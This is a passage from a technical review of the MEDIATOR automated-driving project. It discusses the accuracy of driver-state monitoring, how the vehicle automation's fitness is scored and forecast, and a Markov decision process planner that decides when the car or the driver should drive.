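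Detecting where a driver is looking has become fairly reliable. *Behavioural markers for degraded human performance* (Borowsky, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2020), an earlier MEDIATOR report, gives an F-score of 92.75% for recognising that the eyes were off the road. An F-score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases detected. It is harder to tell whether a glance was a distraction. Drivers in one on-road study complained of false warnings when they looked around at a junction to cross it safely. A newer version of AttenD has separate buffers that drain and refill at different rates depending on the situation, but such context-aware methods are still at the research stage.

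The MEDIATOR project tried to detect discomfort from facial expressions. In two simulator studies with a total of 81 participants, an automated car repeatedly drove up close behind a truck. On average, people pressed their lips together, pushed their heads back and raised their inner brows. The pattern was stable across the group but too unreliable to show whether a particular person was uncomfortable at a particular moment. For its trials, the project therefore predicted discomfort from a list of situations that drivers tend to dislike. The list gave car-following, for example, a 55% chance of being uncomfortable.

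### From markers to a fitness value

MEDIATOR expresses driver fitness as a length of time so that its decision logic can compare it with how long the automation can drive. Connected Automated Driving's *MEDIATOR behind the scenes* (2021) defines time to driver fitness as the time until the driver can safely drive manually again, and time to driver unfitness as the time until the driver can no longer safely perform the task at hand. Fatigue and distraction determine both.

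These times feed into the Integrated Driver State Fitness Value, an overall value for the driver's state now and in the near future. Connected Automated Driving counts four factors in it but describes only three: the two fitness times and comfort. The likeliest explanation is that comfort counts twice, because MEDIATOR's functional requirements list a time to driver comfort and a time to driver discomfort alongside the fitness times. On that reading, the four factors are:

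- time to driver fitness, for a driver who is currently unfit;
- time to driver unfitness, for a driver who is currently fit;
- time to driver comfort, for a driver who is currently uncomfortable;
- time to driver discomfort, for a driver who is currently comfortable.

In addition to a fitness score, the driver module reports why fitness has fallen, which actions could restore it, how much improvement to expect and how much time is available. The score alone is not enough for the decision logic to choose what to do, because a distracted driver and a sleepy one could have the same score but need different help.

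The same activity can also improve one part of a driver's state and worsen another. In one simulator study by Borowsky and her co-authors, drivers supervising level 2 automation were less sleepy if they played a memory game. In another of their simulator studies, the probability that a level 2 driver identified a hazard was about 0.54 with a second task and 0.91 without one. Giving a bored driver something to do, one of the preventive actions in the mediating approach, could therefore make the driver more alert but less aware of the road.

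The Mediator system calculates the fitness times with decision trees, which combine current estimates of fatigue and distraction with time allowances set by experts. Ahlström and colleagues acknowledge how uncertain these times are. No system can predict when a driver will next look away, though an incoming message suggests it may be soon. Once a driver starts a task, typical completion times give some idea of how long the distraction will last. Mathematical models can forecast sleepiness from sleep history and time of day, but they are not very accurate for individuals.

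### Example: looking up from a phone

The numbers in this example are assumed. A rested driver is steering by hand at 100 km/h and looks down for five seconds to read a message, during which the car travels about 140 metres. The buffer refills as fast as it drains, and the driver must look at the road for five seconds to take in the traffic again.

| Seconds since looking down | Driver looks at | Buffer | Time to driver fitness |
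|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Phone | Empty | 8 seconds |
| 5 | Road | Empty, starting to refill | 5 seconds |
| 7 | Road | Full | 3 seconds |
| 10 | Road | Full | 0 seconds |

After two seconds, the system classifies the driver as distracted. It estimates three more seconds of reading and five of catching up with the traffic, so the time to driver fitness is eight seconds. After seven seconds, the buffer is full and AttenD would rate the driver as fully attentive. A system that relied on the buffer alone would therefore classify the driver as fit three seconds too early, before the driver understands the traffic.

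After ten seconds, the driver is fit, but how long that will last is uncertain. Judging by fatigue alone, the time to driver unfitness might be an hour or more, but it could be a few seconds if the driver decides to reply.

### A framework for driver fitness

MEDIATOR built its monitoring before anyone had formally worked out what driver fitness consists of. De Winkel, Christoph and van Nes (2024) took a first step in *Towards a framework of driver fitness*. Their framework has two dimensions: the availability of a driver's cognitive and physiological resources, and how the driver allocates them. An exhausted driver has too few resources available, while a driver who is texting may have plenty but allocates them to the phone.

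Five risk factors affect these dimensions: fatigue or drowsiness, distraction or inattention, intoxication, sudden incapacitation (such as a seizure) and speeding. Speeding fits less well because it mainly raises the demands of driving.

The study used US crash data to estimate how much each factor contributes to crashes. Relative risk (*RR*) is the risk of a crash with the factor divided by the risk without it. The population attributable fraction is the share of all crashes that would not happen without the factor, so it also depends on how common the factor is.

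| Risk factor | Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden incapacitation | 32.1 | 1.3% |
| Alcohol intoxication | 11.3 | 6.8% |
| Fatigue or drowsiness | 5.0 | 5.9% |
| Speeding | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| Inattention or distraction | 0.24 | −41.6% |

For fatal crashes, the relative risk was 47.3 for alcohol and 9.4 for speeding, and each accounted for about a quarter of the total.

Taken literally, the last row would mean that inattention protects drivers. De Winkel and colleagues attribute it to crash records that under-represent inattention. The usual formula for the attributable fraction shows how large the gap must be:

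*AF* = *p*(*RR* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1))

Here *p* is the share of driving in which the factor is present. If the figures come from this formula, they imply that drivers were inattentive about 39% of the time, but that inattention was recorded in only about 13% of crashes. This gap is easy to believe, because police can test a driver's breath after a crash but can rarely establish where the driver was looking.

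Records of fatigue have a similar problem. Ahlström and colleagues cite official US figures showing that drowsy drivers were involved in 1.6% of road deaths, but *Tracking Vigilance While Driving* (2026) quotes an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimate that drowsiness plays a part in 16 to 21% of fatal crashes. De Winkel and colleagues also call for better data on intoxication, reckless driving and sudden incapacitation.

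The estimates are crude, but they suggest that MEDIATOR left out the two conditions that most increase an individual driver's risk, incapacitation and intoxication. Cameras cannot yet detect drunkenness reliably, but incapacitation is easier to recognise indirectly. Euro NCAP counts drivers as unresponsive if they do not look back at the road within three seconds of a warning, or if their eyes are closed or off the road for more than six seconds.

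### How accurate detection is

The highest accuracies tend to come from the most controlled conditions. *Accuracy–latency trade-offs and absent embedded validation in deep learning driver drowsiness detection*, a 2026 systematic review, found accuracies above 95% in some experiments that combined several types of sensor, and up to 99.89% for a method based on slow eye movements. But facial markers can lose more than 40% of their performance in poor light or when something covers the face.

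The tasks researchers set their detectors vary just as much. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) reports 92% accuracy, with false alarms in 6% of cases and misses in about 3%. Its ten participants sat at a computer with a webcam and acted drowsy, so the test shows that the software can recognise closed eyes, which is much easier than recognising a tired driver. *Innovative Driver Monitoring Systems and On-Board-Vehicle Devices in a Smart-Road Scenario*, an overview from 2025, describes a simulator study of 30 people that used heart rate and breathing. Accuracy was 91% when distinguishing three levels of drowsiness but 67% with five. The lower accuracy with five levels is a problem for a mediating system, which needs to notice gradual changes to act early.

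Results often fail to carry over to new data. *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2025) re-ran published methods on open data and got several results that differed markedly from the originals. The best of four methods reached 88% accuracy. The training data are also often narrow. The detector in *Generalizing ECG-based fatigue detection across fatigue-induction paradigms using deep learning* (2026) was trained on 14 healthy people, with an average age under 23, who took reaction tests after 28 to 30 hours awake. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) warns that systems trained on one dataset may perform poorly on drowsiness with a different cause, such as boredom on an empty road.

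MEDIATOR trained its own detectors to predict whether a driver would give a Karolinska rating of 7 or more, using the Swedish motorway study's recordings of daytime and night-time driving.

| | Generic model | Model with data from the same driver |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 76% | 90% |
| Heart rate | 78.9% | 86.5% |

The generic figures are the better guide to how a car would perform with a new driver, and by those figures it would be wrong more than a fifth of the time. FITDRIVE, another European project, detected driver states with 84% accuracy after 30 days of learning, according to CORDIS's *A tailored way to determine one's fitness to drive*. That is slightly worse than MEDIATOR's personalised models, but FITDRIVE's result came from working vans and trucks.

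Accuracy can also be misleading when fatigue is rare. Ahlström and colleagues cite a well-validated commercial system that, measured against lane departures, detected 23% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and gave no alarm in 96% of the others (its specificity). Suppose such a system monitors 1,000 minutes of driving, in 50 of which the driver is dangerously drowsy. It would detect about 12 of the 50 and raise 38 false alarms, so it would miss about three-quarters of the dangerous minutes and most of its alarms would be false. Its accuracy would still be 92%, compared with 95% for a system that never gave an alarm.

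### What a wrong estimate costs

In an ordinary warning system, a false alarm annoys the driver, and a miss usually leaves the driver no worse off than without the system. When the estimate determines whether the human or the automation drives, either error can give control to the less fit of the two.

A false alarm means that the system judges a fit driver to be unfit. If the automation is working well, this causes an unnecessary handover or an unwelcome offer of one. If the automation is near its limit, the system might stop the car on a motorway instead of letting a capable driver take over. A miss means that the system judges an unfit driver to be fit. It might then leave a drowsy person steering when the automation could drive better or, worse, return control to a drowsy person at the end of the operational design domain.

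Decision theory offers a simple rule for balancing the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that the driver is unfit, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Treating the driver as unfit has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and treating the driver as fit has an expected cost of *pM*. The system should therefore treat the driver as unfit when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing an unfit driver is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should act once the probability that the driver is unfit passes 10%. If the two errors are equally harmful, it should wait until 50%. Both harms depend on how well the automation is working, so the threshold should vary with the situation. Ahlström and colleagues note that researchers do not yet know how well overall driver fitness predicts safety, so nobody has the numbers needed to apply this rule.

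They recommend tuning fatigue detectors to avoid missing drivers at levels 8 and 9 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. The car makers they interviewed worried more about false alarms, which can lead drivers to switch safety functions off. These companies would rather use monitoring to delay collision warnings for attentive drivers, but a driver wrongly judged attentive would then get the warning too late.

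The guidelines also state that no safety-critical system, such as one that hands control from the automation to the human, should rely on driver monitoring. They add that forecasts of the driver's state should not yet inform safety-critical decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the mediating approach, which depends on such estimates and forecasts. The guidelines do allow forecasts to prompt an offer that the driver can refuse, such as a suggestion to switch on the automation before a traffic jam. Because the detectors are wrong so often, their estimates alone can probably support only offers and alerts.

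### What the sensors cannot see

A driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Gaze shows where the eyes point, but people do not take in everything they look at, and they notice some things at the edge of their vision. Drivers who are lost in thought tend to scan the road less widely and may miss things they should have checked. Researchers find this state difficult to induce, detect and verify. They often use a questionnaire about mental workload instead, but it is unreliable because minds wander under both high and low workload. Developers told the MEDIATOR team that systems for detecting a wandering mind were not ready for the market. Heart signals are also ambiguous, because a slower and more variable heartbeat can mean that the driver is drowsy or merely relaxed.

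Differences between people account for 50 to 95% of the variation in how they respond to lack of sleep, according to research that Ahlström and colleagues cite. One person's normal blink may be as long as another's tired one. The project's results show that learning a driver's pattern helps, but this takes several days of recordings, which a hire car or a newly bought one would not have. Detecting severe sleepiness takes less personal data because the signs are more obvious. Very short or tall drivers may also not fit in the camera's view, and some glasses cause reflections or block infrared light.

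A driver can be alert without being ready to resume control. Someone watching a film on a level 3 journey may be wide awake but unaware of the traffic, with a laptop on their knees and their hands full. Drivers are allowed to look away at that level, so distraction is weak evidence of whether they could take over in time. A system would have to assess the driver's posture, hands, current activity and knowledge of the traffic, and it can only roughly estimate the last of these. TRL's *Review of Driver State Monitoring Technologies* found that nobody had yet proposed specific test standards for systems that check whether a level 3 driver is available.

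The gap between looking awake and being fit to drive is widest just after sleep, which level 4 automation may allow. People who have just woken can be confused and slow even with their eyes open, though most of these effects pass within 30 minutes. How long they last depends on the stage of sleep, the time of day and how much the person had slept before. Ahlström and colleagues suggest that using this information to decide when to wake the driver may be easier than measuring the grogginess as it wears off.

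## Estimating whether the automation is fit to drive

A driver monitor can look for known signs of fatigue and distraction, but there are no equivalent signs that automation is unfit to drive. When MEDIATOR's partners drew up the requirements for their automation module, they found no established method for assessing automation fitness, so they had to start by defining poor performance.

They counted the automation as degraded if the driver switched it off or overrode it because its actions seemed wrong, if it shut itself down or went into a fallback mode, or if it caused a crash. They planned to score its fitness by the rate of deactivations and overrides, with a lower rate meaning higher fitness.

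Deactivations are easy to count but hard to interpret, because a driver may brake to avoid a collision or to stop for petrol. In *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of recordings from everyday level 2 driving, drivers initiated more than nine in ten takeovers. *DRARL* (2025) describes software that tries to separate real failures from casual disengagements, in which the driving system did nothing wrong. The software recognised 2,221 of 2,400 video frames from casual disengagements.

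Overrides do give some information about whether the automation is fit to drive. Christoph and colleagues cite an analysis of self-driving tests in California in which the monthly rates of manual and automatic disengagement correlated at 0.73. Difficult roads may raise both rates. The analysts attributed the correlation to trust, saying that drivers who see the automation shut down more often trust it less.

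Manufacturers rarely reveal how their systems work, so an outside estimator has to treat the automation as a black box and learn its limits by watching it drive. Because those limits vary between cars, a method that works for one car may need new data for another.

### How MEDIATOR scored the automation

De Campos, Knauss and colleagues (2024), in *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*, describe the module that the project eventually built. It ran in a Volvo XC90 with Pilot Assist, a level 2 system, and worked in five steps:

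1. Match the car's GPS position to a map that divides the route into 10-metre segments, and look up the type of road, lane markings, bends and junctions in each.
2. Add what can change during the trip: roadworks, weather, traffic, and whether the car detects the lane well enough for Pilot Assist to be available.
3. Give each condition a coefficient between 0 (rules the automation out) and 1 (has no effect), and multiply them into a score.
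4. Compare the score with a threshold to decide whether the automation is fit.
5. Repeat this for the segments ahead and convert distances into times, using the car's expected speed.

The score *A* runs from 0 to 5:

*A* = 5 × *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

Each *x* is the coefficient for one condition. The researchers set the coefficients using engineering judgement and 20 hours of driving on a 60 km route. Light rain has a coefficient of 0.83, heavy rain and roadworks 0.75, and a sharp bend 0.5. A roundabout, a motorway slip road or a missing centre marking has a coefficient of 0. Any urban road also has a coefficient of 0 because the researchers judged Pilot Assist unsafe there, although drivers can switch it on. The score therefore takes account of the operational design domain as well as what the car technically allows.

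The main threshold is 3.76. Heavy rain or roadworks alone gives a score of 3.75, so either is just enough to make the automation unfit. Light rain alone gives 4.15, which passes, but light rain in congested traffic gives 3.44, which fails. Although the score is numerical, it works mostly as a set of rules about which conditions, alone or together, rule out automation.

Multiplying the coefficients assumes that each condition reduces fitness by the same proportion regardless of the others. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives reason to doubt this, because in its simulations of the Apollo driving system, failures rarely came from one extreme factor and more often came from particular combinations of distance and speed. Some failures occurred when the car was more than 30 seconds from a collision at its current closing speed. A score with one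 coefficient per condition would miss a dangerous combination of values that are harmless separately.

The coefficients for rain also combine its effect on the sensors with its effect on the difficulty of driving. *DEV* (2025), a later framework for adjusting the level of automation to the driver, the environment and the vehicle, has a separate index for the complexity of the environment.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* ties automation fitness to the level of automation, so the module should in principle produce an estimate for each level the car offers. A car might be fit for level 2 in light rain, with the driver watching, but unfit for level 3. The Volvo had only a level 2 system, so the road tests did not cover higher levels. Cars with level 3 or 4 systems may provide more data on their own condition. Christoph and colleagues interpret the car industry's functional safety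 standard, ISO 26262, as requiring such systems to monitor their current performance and remaining capabilities.

### Time to automation fitness and unfitness

The forecast consists of two times, which match the ones MEDIATOR uses for drivers. Time to automation unfitness applies while the automation is driving, and is the time until it can no longer drive safely. Time to automation fitness applies while it is not driving, and is the time until it can do so. If *A*(*t*) is the score predicted for *t* seconds from now and *θ* is the threshold, then:

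time to automation unfitness = the smallest *t* for which *A*(*t*) < *θ*

time to automation fitness = the smallest *t* for which *A*(*t*) ≥ *θ*

Connected Automated Driving describes the forecast as a most likely value with a worst case and a best case. De Campos and colleagues give corresponding thresholds of 3.76 for the likely case, 4.95 for a conservative estimate and 1.99 for an optimistic one. Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h on a clear motorway, with light rain 2 km ahead, roadworks in the rain at 3 km and its exit at 5 km.

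| Distance ahead | Time | Score | Conservative | Likely | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 seconds | 5.00 | Fit | Fit | Fit |
| Rain begins | 72 seconds | 4.15 | Unfit | Fit | Fit |
| Roadworks begin | 108 seconds | 3.11 | Unfit | Unfit | Fit |
| Exit | 180 seconds | 0 | Unfit | Unfit | Unfit |

The time to automation unfitness is therefore 108 seconds, with a range from 72 to 180. This time also depends on speed. If the roadworks slow the car to 50 km/h, the car will take 252 seconds to reach the exit. After the exit, the driver has control and the module estimates the time to automation fitness. If the next suitable road is 10 km away and the car averages 60 km/h, that time is ten minutes.

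The module also reports the main reason for the loss of fitness, which it takes from the lowest coefficient. Christoph and colleagues wanted the module to suggest remedies too. For example, if trucks have worn away the markings in the right-hand lane, moving to the left-hand lane might restore the automation's fitness without a takeover.

### When only part of the automation is fit

The Volvo's score cannot represent what van Nes and colleagues call partial fitness, as when worn lane markings prevent automated steering but not speed control. Because the score is a product, a missing centre marking reduces it to zero, even though cruise control can keep its distance from the car ahead without lane markings.

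If each function had its own score, steering would score 0 on a motorway in light rain with no centre marking. Speed control, calculated without the marking, would score 4.15 if rain affected it as much as it affects the combined system. The driver could then take over the steering and leave the speed to the car. In the BATON recordings, drivers already used one function without the other for 16.3% of driving time.

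Fitness also depends on what a component has to do. Christoph and colleagues give the example of a degraded front radar, which matters less in a traffic jam than at motorway speed.

Splitting the two functions, however, can cause mode confusion. If the estimator rates the whole system unfit when only one function is, the driver loses a working function but has a simpler task to understand. Separate scores are probably still useful to the decision logic, even if the car then switches both functions off together.

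### Foreseeable limits and sudden failures

A car that knows its route can use a map to predict, several minutes ahead, that it will leave the automation's operational design domain at a motorway exit. It can also anticipate roundabouts, sharp bends, registered roadworks and even some events that are abrupt for a camera, such as the burst of light at the end of a tunnel. Rain and congestion are harder to time, but weather and traffic services can give some warning.

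MEDIATOR's road tests suggest that forecasts of this kind can work. Seven test drivers drove a fixed Swedish route of motorway, rural and urban roads for a total of 70 hours. The module's predictions had F-scores of 99.4% for stretches where the automation was available and 98.1% for stretches where it was not. Most predicted times were within 20 seconds of the actual ones, and the largest errors were about a minute. Errors grew with the length of the stretch, for stretches of up to ten minutes, but the module kept updating its estimates as the car got closer. Without those updates, an error of 20 seconds would use up most of the 30 seconds' notice the system gave before a takeover.

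Those figures are probably close to the best case. De Campos and colleagues repeatedly corrected the map data for the route and warn that the scores may reflect this. They did not aim to show that the method works equally well on unfamiliar roads. The car had no live weather or traffic data during validation of the design, so they examined those inputs in simulation.

The car depends on its sensors to detect a pedestrian who steps out, another car that cuts in or debris that fell onto the road a minute ago, because maps and online services do not help with these. Christoph and colleagues put the range of radar at about 250 metres and that of lidar, which measures distance with laser light, at about 200. At 100 km/h, a car covers 250 metres in nine seconds, and it may recognise an unfamiliar object long after the object comes within range, or never. Hardware may also fail without warning.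 Test data can show how often a sensor fails on average, but a driver can't use that average to predict whether it will fail in the next five minutes.

Christoph and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty caused by noisy measurements and uncertainty caused by missing information, such as what is hidden behind a truck or what another driver intends to do. An estimator can allow for noise by widening its range of times, but it has no comparable way to allow for an object that no sensor has detected. A time to automation unfitness of eight minutes therefore means only that the car will reach no known limit for eight minutes, not that the automation will drive safely for that long.

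### Predicting failures seconds ahead

Recent research tries to predict the automation's failures shortly before they happen. *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) describes LKAlert, a system that predicts lane-keeping failures one to three seconds ahead. It feeds dashcam images and vehicle data to a vision-language model, an AI model that handles both images and text. The model gives a warning and a short reason, such as a sharp curve ahead. Common causes of failure were faded or hidden lane lines and poor contrast between the lines and the road.

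LKAlert's test set had 1,000 samples, 456 of which called for a warning. The system caught 47% of those, and 78% of its warnings were correct, so it missed about 243 and gave about 60 false alarms in the 544 normal samples, or one in nine. At its speed of about two samples a second, it would give a false alarm every four or five seconds of normal driving unless it smoothed its output. The samples that called for a warning also included moments when the lane keeping had already gone wrong, which makes the task easier than pure prediction.

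BATON instead tests whether a model can predict that the driver is about to take over. Its benchmark covers 162 hours of driving by 150 people, with 1,793 takeovers. With one false alarm allowed per hour, the best model predicted 28% of takeovers. The median warning was three seconds, the longest the test allowed.

Most of that success came from data that showed the driver starting to brake or steer. When Wang and colleagues hid those signals and cut off the data at least a second before the driver acted, the models detected at most 2% of takeovers at the same false-alarm rate. Giving the models up to a minute of earlier data did not help.

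The researchers also tested a predictor already used in openpilot, a driver-assistance program, to estimate the probability that openpilot will disengage. Their measure combines the share of takeovers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Guessing would score about 0.12, openpilot's predictor scored 0.29, and an outside model with access to the driver's braking and steering scored 0.77. The comparison covers only five test routes.

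These results are discouraging for early warning, but they are weaker evidence about automation fitness than they seem. Drivers often take over for reasons that no measurement of the automation could reveal. A better test would count only takeovers that prevented an error, which someone would have to judge case by case. Even with better labels, some events leave little time for a warning. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined 1,887 episodes in which a car with driver assistance on began closing on the vehicle ahead. In 308 of them, the assistance disengaged within three seconds.

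### When the automation is confidently wrong

A deeper objection is that automation may misinterpret a scene and still report high confidence. For example, if roadworks have left old lane markings on the road, the camera may detect a clear line and the car may follow it towards the wrong lane while the internal signals all look normal. Christoph and colleagues list leftover markings and shadows that look like edges among the known causes of trouble.

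MEDIATOR's road tests could not have exposed this problem. De Campos and colleagues checked their predictions mainly against the car's own report of whether Pilot Assist was available, on roads they considered suitable. If the module predicted that Pilot Assist would be available, and the car reported it as available while steering at a barrier, the prediction would count as correct. The high F-scores show that the module can predict when the automation will be available, but they do not measure how well the automation will drive.

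The map gives some protection because it doesn't depend on the camera. Registered roadworks lower the score to 3.75 even when the lines look clear, but unregistered ones have no effect.

The usual reply to the objection is to add an independent monitor. LKAlert comes close to one, since it runs a separate lane-detection model beside the car's own. But Wang and Zhou deliberately avoided the best model available, because it would have overestimated what cars from 2019 to 2022 could detect. Their model is meant to fail where the car fails, which is useful for predicting that the lane keeping will lose the lane. To catch a car following the wrong line, a monitor would need to detect the lane correctly when the car does not.

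How much such a monitor helps depends on whether its errors coincide with the automation's. If the automation dangerously misreads a scene once every 10,000 km and the monitor catches 90% of those errors, it will miss one every 100,000 km. But a monitor that catches 90% of errors in general may catch far fewer of the dangerous ones, because camera-based systems tend to misread the same scenes. Adding other types of sensor helps with glare and darkness, which mainly affect cameras, but helps less with dirt or ice on the car, which can impair cameras, radar and lidar together.

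Other researchers examine the driving software's internal state instead of relying on its stated confidence. *SRP* (2026) adds a small predictor that reads a driving model's internal representation of road users, the car and the road, and estimates whether a serious failure is imminent. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier finding that measuring how unusual a scene is can detect new situations, but training on past errors is better for predicting mistakes. The difference matters because a car may handle a strange scene well and fail in an ordinary one. However, training on errors requires many recorded failures, and the predictor probably can't anticipate a failure caused by an obstacle that leaves no trace in the model's representation.

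The driver is the remaining monitor. MEDIATOR's partners expected people to do better than automation in unusual or unexpected situations, and van Nes and colleagues would keep the driver on standby, able to resume control within seconds, whenever the automation's performance is uncertain. This works for uncertainty the system can measure, but if the automation is wrong while its measured uncertainty is low, the same rule would let the driver go to sleep.

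## Choosing an action from the two fitness estimates

Once a mediating system has estimated how fit the driver and the automation are to drive, its decision logic uses the two estimates to choose an action. SWOV's summary of the Mediator system's functional requirements describes this as a cycle. The decision logic detects an event that calls for a response, such as growing drowsiness or an approaching motorway exit, and selects an action based on safety and comfort. It sends the action to the automation or the driver interface, monitors the result, and changes the action or its urgency if necessary.

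MEDIATOR's partners designed the system for three modes, and the choice differs between them. In "continuous mediation", the driver supervises the automation, and the decision logic mostly has to keep the driver attentive. In "driver standby", the driver may look away for a short time, and either the driver or the automation must always be fit to drive. In "time to sleep", the driver may be asleep, so the system has to start waking them long before the automation reaches its limit.

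Vermunt (2020), in *A Markov Decision Process approach to human-autonomous driving control logic*, turned the choice of action into a mathematical problem. The work was a master's thesis at TU Delft. The rest of the Mediator system was still under development, so the model ran only in simulation. Every couple of seconds, it picks one of five actions:

- do nothing;
- raise the automation level, which gives the automation more of the driving;
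- lower the automation level, which gives the driver more of it;
- restore the driver's fitness, for example with an alarm;
- make an emergency stop.

### Planning with a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes a series of choices whose results are uncertain. It has four parts: the states the car can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward for each transition. For example, an attempt to raise the automation level from 1 to 2 might succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave the car at level 1. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

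Solving the problem means finding a policy, a rule that gives the best action for every state. The value *V* of a state *s* is the reward that the car can expect from there on if it always takes the best action:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γV*(*s*′)]

Here *T* is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*′, *R* is the reward for that step, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. Vermunt set it at 0.97, so a reward 20 steps away counts for about 54% of an immediate one. The program starts with rough values and recalculates them until they barely change.

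Vermunt reduced the state to three variables: the current automation level, driver fitness and automation fitness. With four values each, these give 64 possible states. Recording fatigue, distraction, mist, lane markings and every other factor separately would give many more, since ten factors with three values each already produce 59,049.

The reduction can hide differences in prospects, since one of two drivers with a fitness of 2 may be about to tire. Vermunt therefore added time to the state, so that the planner can use a separate forecast for each coming step. The state also gained a record of how much previous alarms have helped. The program plans 20 steps ahead and makes a new plan at every step from updated forecasts. If a step lasts two seconds, the plan covers 40 seconds, whereas a map can give several minutes' notice of a motorway exit. Planning hours ahead in steps of seconds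 would take too many states, so the thesis suggests combining plans on different time scales.

Some actions also take more than one step. To return control to the driver, the system has to give a warning, ask whether the driver is ready and wait for an answer. The model treats such a sequence as a single choice that can run over several steps and fails after a fixed number of attempts.

The rewards cover only comfort. The model handles safety through a separate cost, which for entering an unsafe state exceeds the planner's whole budget, so no plan may include one. Vermunt could instead have put a huge penalty for unsafe states into the rewards, but a program that maximises reward might still choose a plan that incurs the penalty if it brought enough comfort later. An emergency stop takes five steps, and the car must remain in a safe state throughout, so the planner orders a stop as soon as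 waiting any longer would leave too little time for one.

### When an automation level is safe

The thesis defines safety by the fitness that each automation level requires. Its four levels are generic and do not match the SAE levels. Level 0 is manual driving. Level 3 requires no fitness from the driver, so it is closer to SAE level 4.

| Automation level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver fitness needed | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
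| Automation fitness needed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Level *L* is safe if automation fitness *A* is at least *L* and driver fitness *D* is at least 3 − *L*. The second condition is the same as saying that *L* must be at least 3 − *D*, so the safe levels are those for which

3 − *D* ≤ *L* ≤ *A*

Such a level exists only if 3 − *D* is no greater than *A*, which means that

*A* + *D* ≥ 3

If the two scores add up to exactly 3, one level is safe, and each further point of fitness adds another, whether it comes from the driver or from the automation. The full set of safe levels is:

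| | Automation 0 | Automation 1 | Automation 2 | Automation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 3 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Driver 2 | None | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Driver 1 | None | None | 2 | 2, 3 |
| Driver 0 | None | None | None | 3 |

This rule checks whether the driver and the automation are each fit enough for their part of the driving, not which of them is fitter. For example, with a driver fitness of 3 and an automation fitness of 1, level 1 is as safe as level 0, even though the driver scores much higher. However, Connected Automated Driving and SWOV both describe the Mediator system as deciding who is fittest to drive.

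The difference matters most when no level is safe. A slightly tired driver in heavy rain might have a fitness of 2 while the automation has 0. The rule then requires a stop, even when Christoph and colleagues would let the driver continue. Finding the least bad option requires comparing the driver, the automation and the stop, which a test of who is fit enough doesn't do.

The rule also determines what has to happen before a predicted change in fitness. Suppose the car is at level 2 with a driver fitness of 1 and an automation fitness of 2, so level 2 is the only safe level. In 12 steps, automation fitness will fall to 1. No level will then be safe unless the driver's fitness has risen to 2, which would make level 1 safe.

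If an alarm raises driver fitness to 2 before the change, levels 1 and 2 are both safe for a while, and the car can move down to level 1 during that time. If the move takes up to three steps, it has to begin by step 9. But the alarm has to work by step 7, because an emergency stop takes five steps and has to begin by then. If the driver is still unfit at step 7, the car would begin the stop, even though there might have been time to wake them.

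### Comfort decides between safe levels

When several levels are safe, the rewards determine which one the planner chooses. Vermunt wrote three sets of rewards for drivers with different tastes.

| | Prefers automation | Prefers manual driving | Prefers few changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step at level 0 | 80 | 110 | 90 |
| Each step at level 1 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Each step at level 2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
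| Each step at level 3 | 110 | 80 | 90 |
| Each change of level | −10 | −10 | −100 |
| Each alarm | −10 | −10 | −10 |

In a simulated 30-step trip with the same fitness scores, the three sets led to clearly different driving. With the first, the planner kept the car at the highest available level of automation for as long as possible. With the second, it raised the level only when the driver's fitness was about to fall. With the third, it changed the level only when safety required it.

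The penalty for a change strongly affects how often control switches. For a driver who prefers automation, going up one level and down again incurs a total penalty of 20, and each step at the higher level adds 10 to the reward. Ignoring the discount, the change increases the total reward if the higher level lasts three steps. At two seconds a step, the planner would change the driver's role twice for six seconds at the higher level. Few drivers would find that comfortable, and Inagaki's evidence on short cycles of manual and automatic control suggests that it would also make them drive worse.

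The model assumes that the decision logic fully controls the automation level. Vermunt acknowledges that letting the driver choose the level would make planning much harder, because the car might no longer follow the plan.

### How the planner performed in simulation

The simulations compared the planner with a short rule-based program that looks one step ahead. The program checks whether it would be safe to raise the level, do nothing, lower the level or sound an alarm, in that order, and takes the first safe action. If none is safe, it orders an emergency stop.

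The main test, called the base case, lasts 120 steps and came from a MEDIATOR colleague, Bram Bakker. The driver is briefly distracted twice while the automation is available. At step 43 the driver becomes sleepy, and a few steps later the automation loses its fitness. The planner sounded the alarm and began lowering the automation level before the automation lost its fitness, and it completed the trip. The rule-based program made an emergency stop at step 47, when the automation's fitness was falling and the driver was still unfit.

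This shows the value of looking ahead, but the test favored the planner. One alarm removed all of the driver's sleepiness for the rest of the trip, which is unrealistic. The method the planner was compared with was also very simple. A rule-based program that used the same forecasts might have sounded the alarm in time too.

In another scenario, the planner dealt with a distraction by sounding the alarm early. A bad road then reduced the driver's fitness just as the automation was about to lose its own. No alarm could solve that problem, so the planner ordered a stop at step 27. The rule-based program had stopped much earlier because it needed to sound the alarm and lower the level in the same step. In a third scenario, two alarms in a row would have restored the driver's fitness, but both programs stopped the car. The planner did so earlier, which left more time for the stop.

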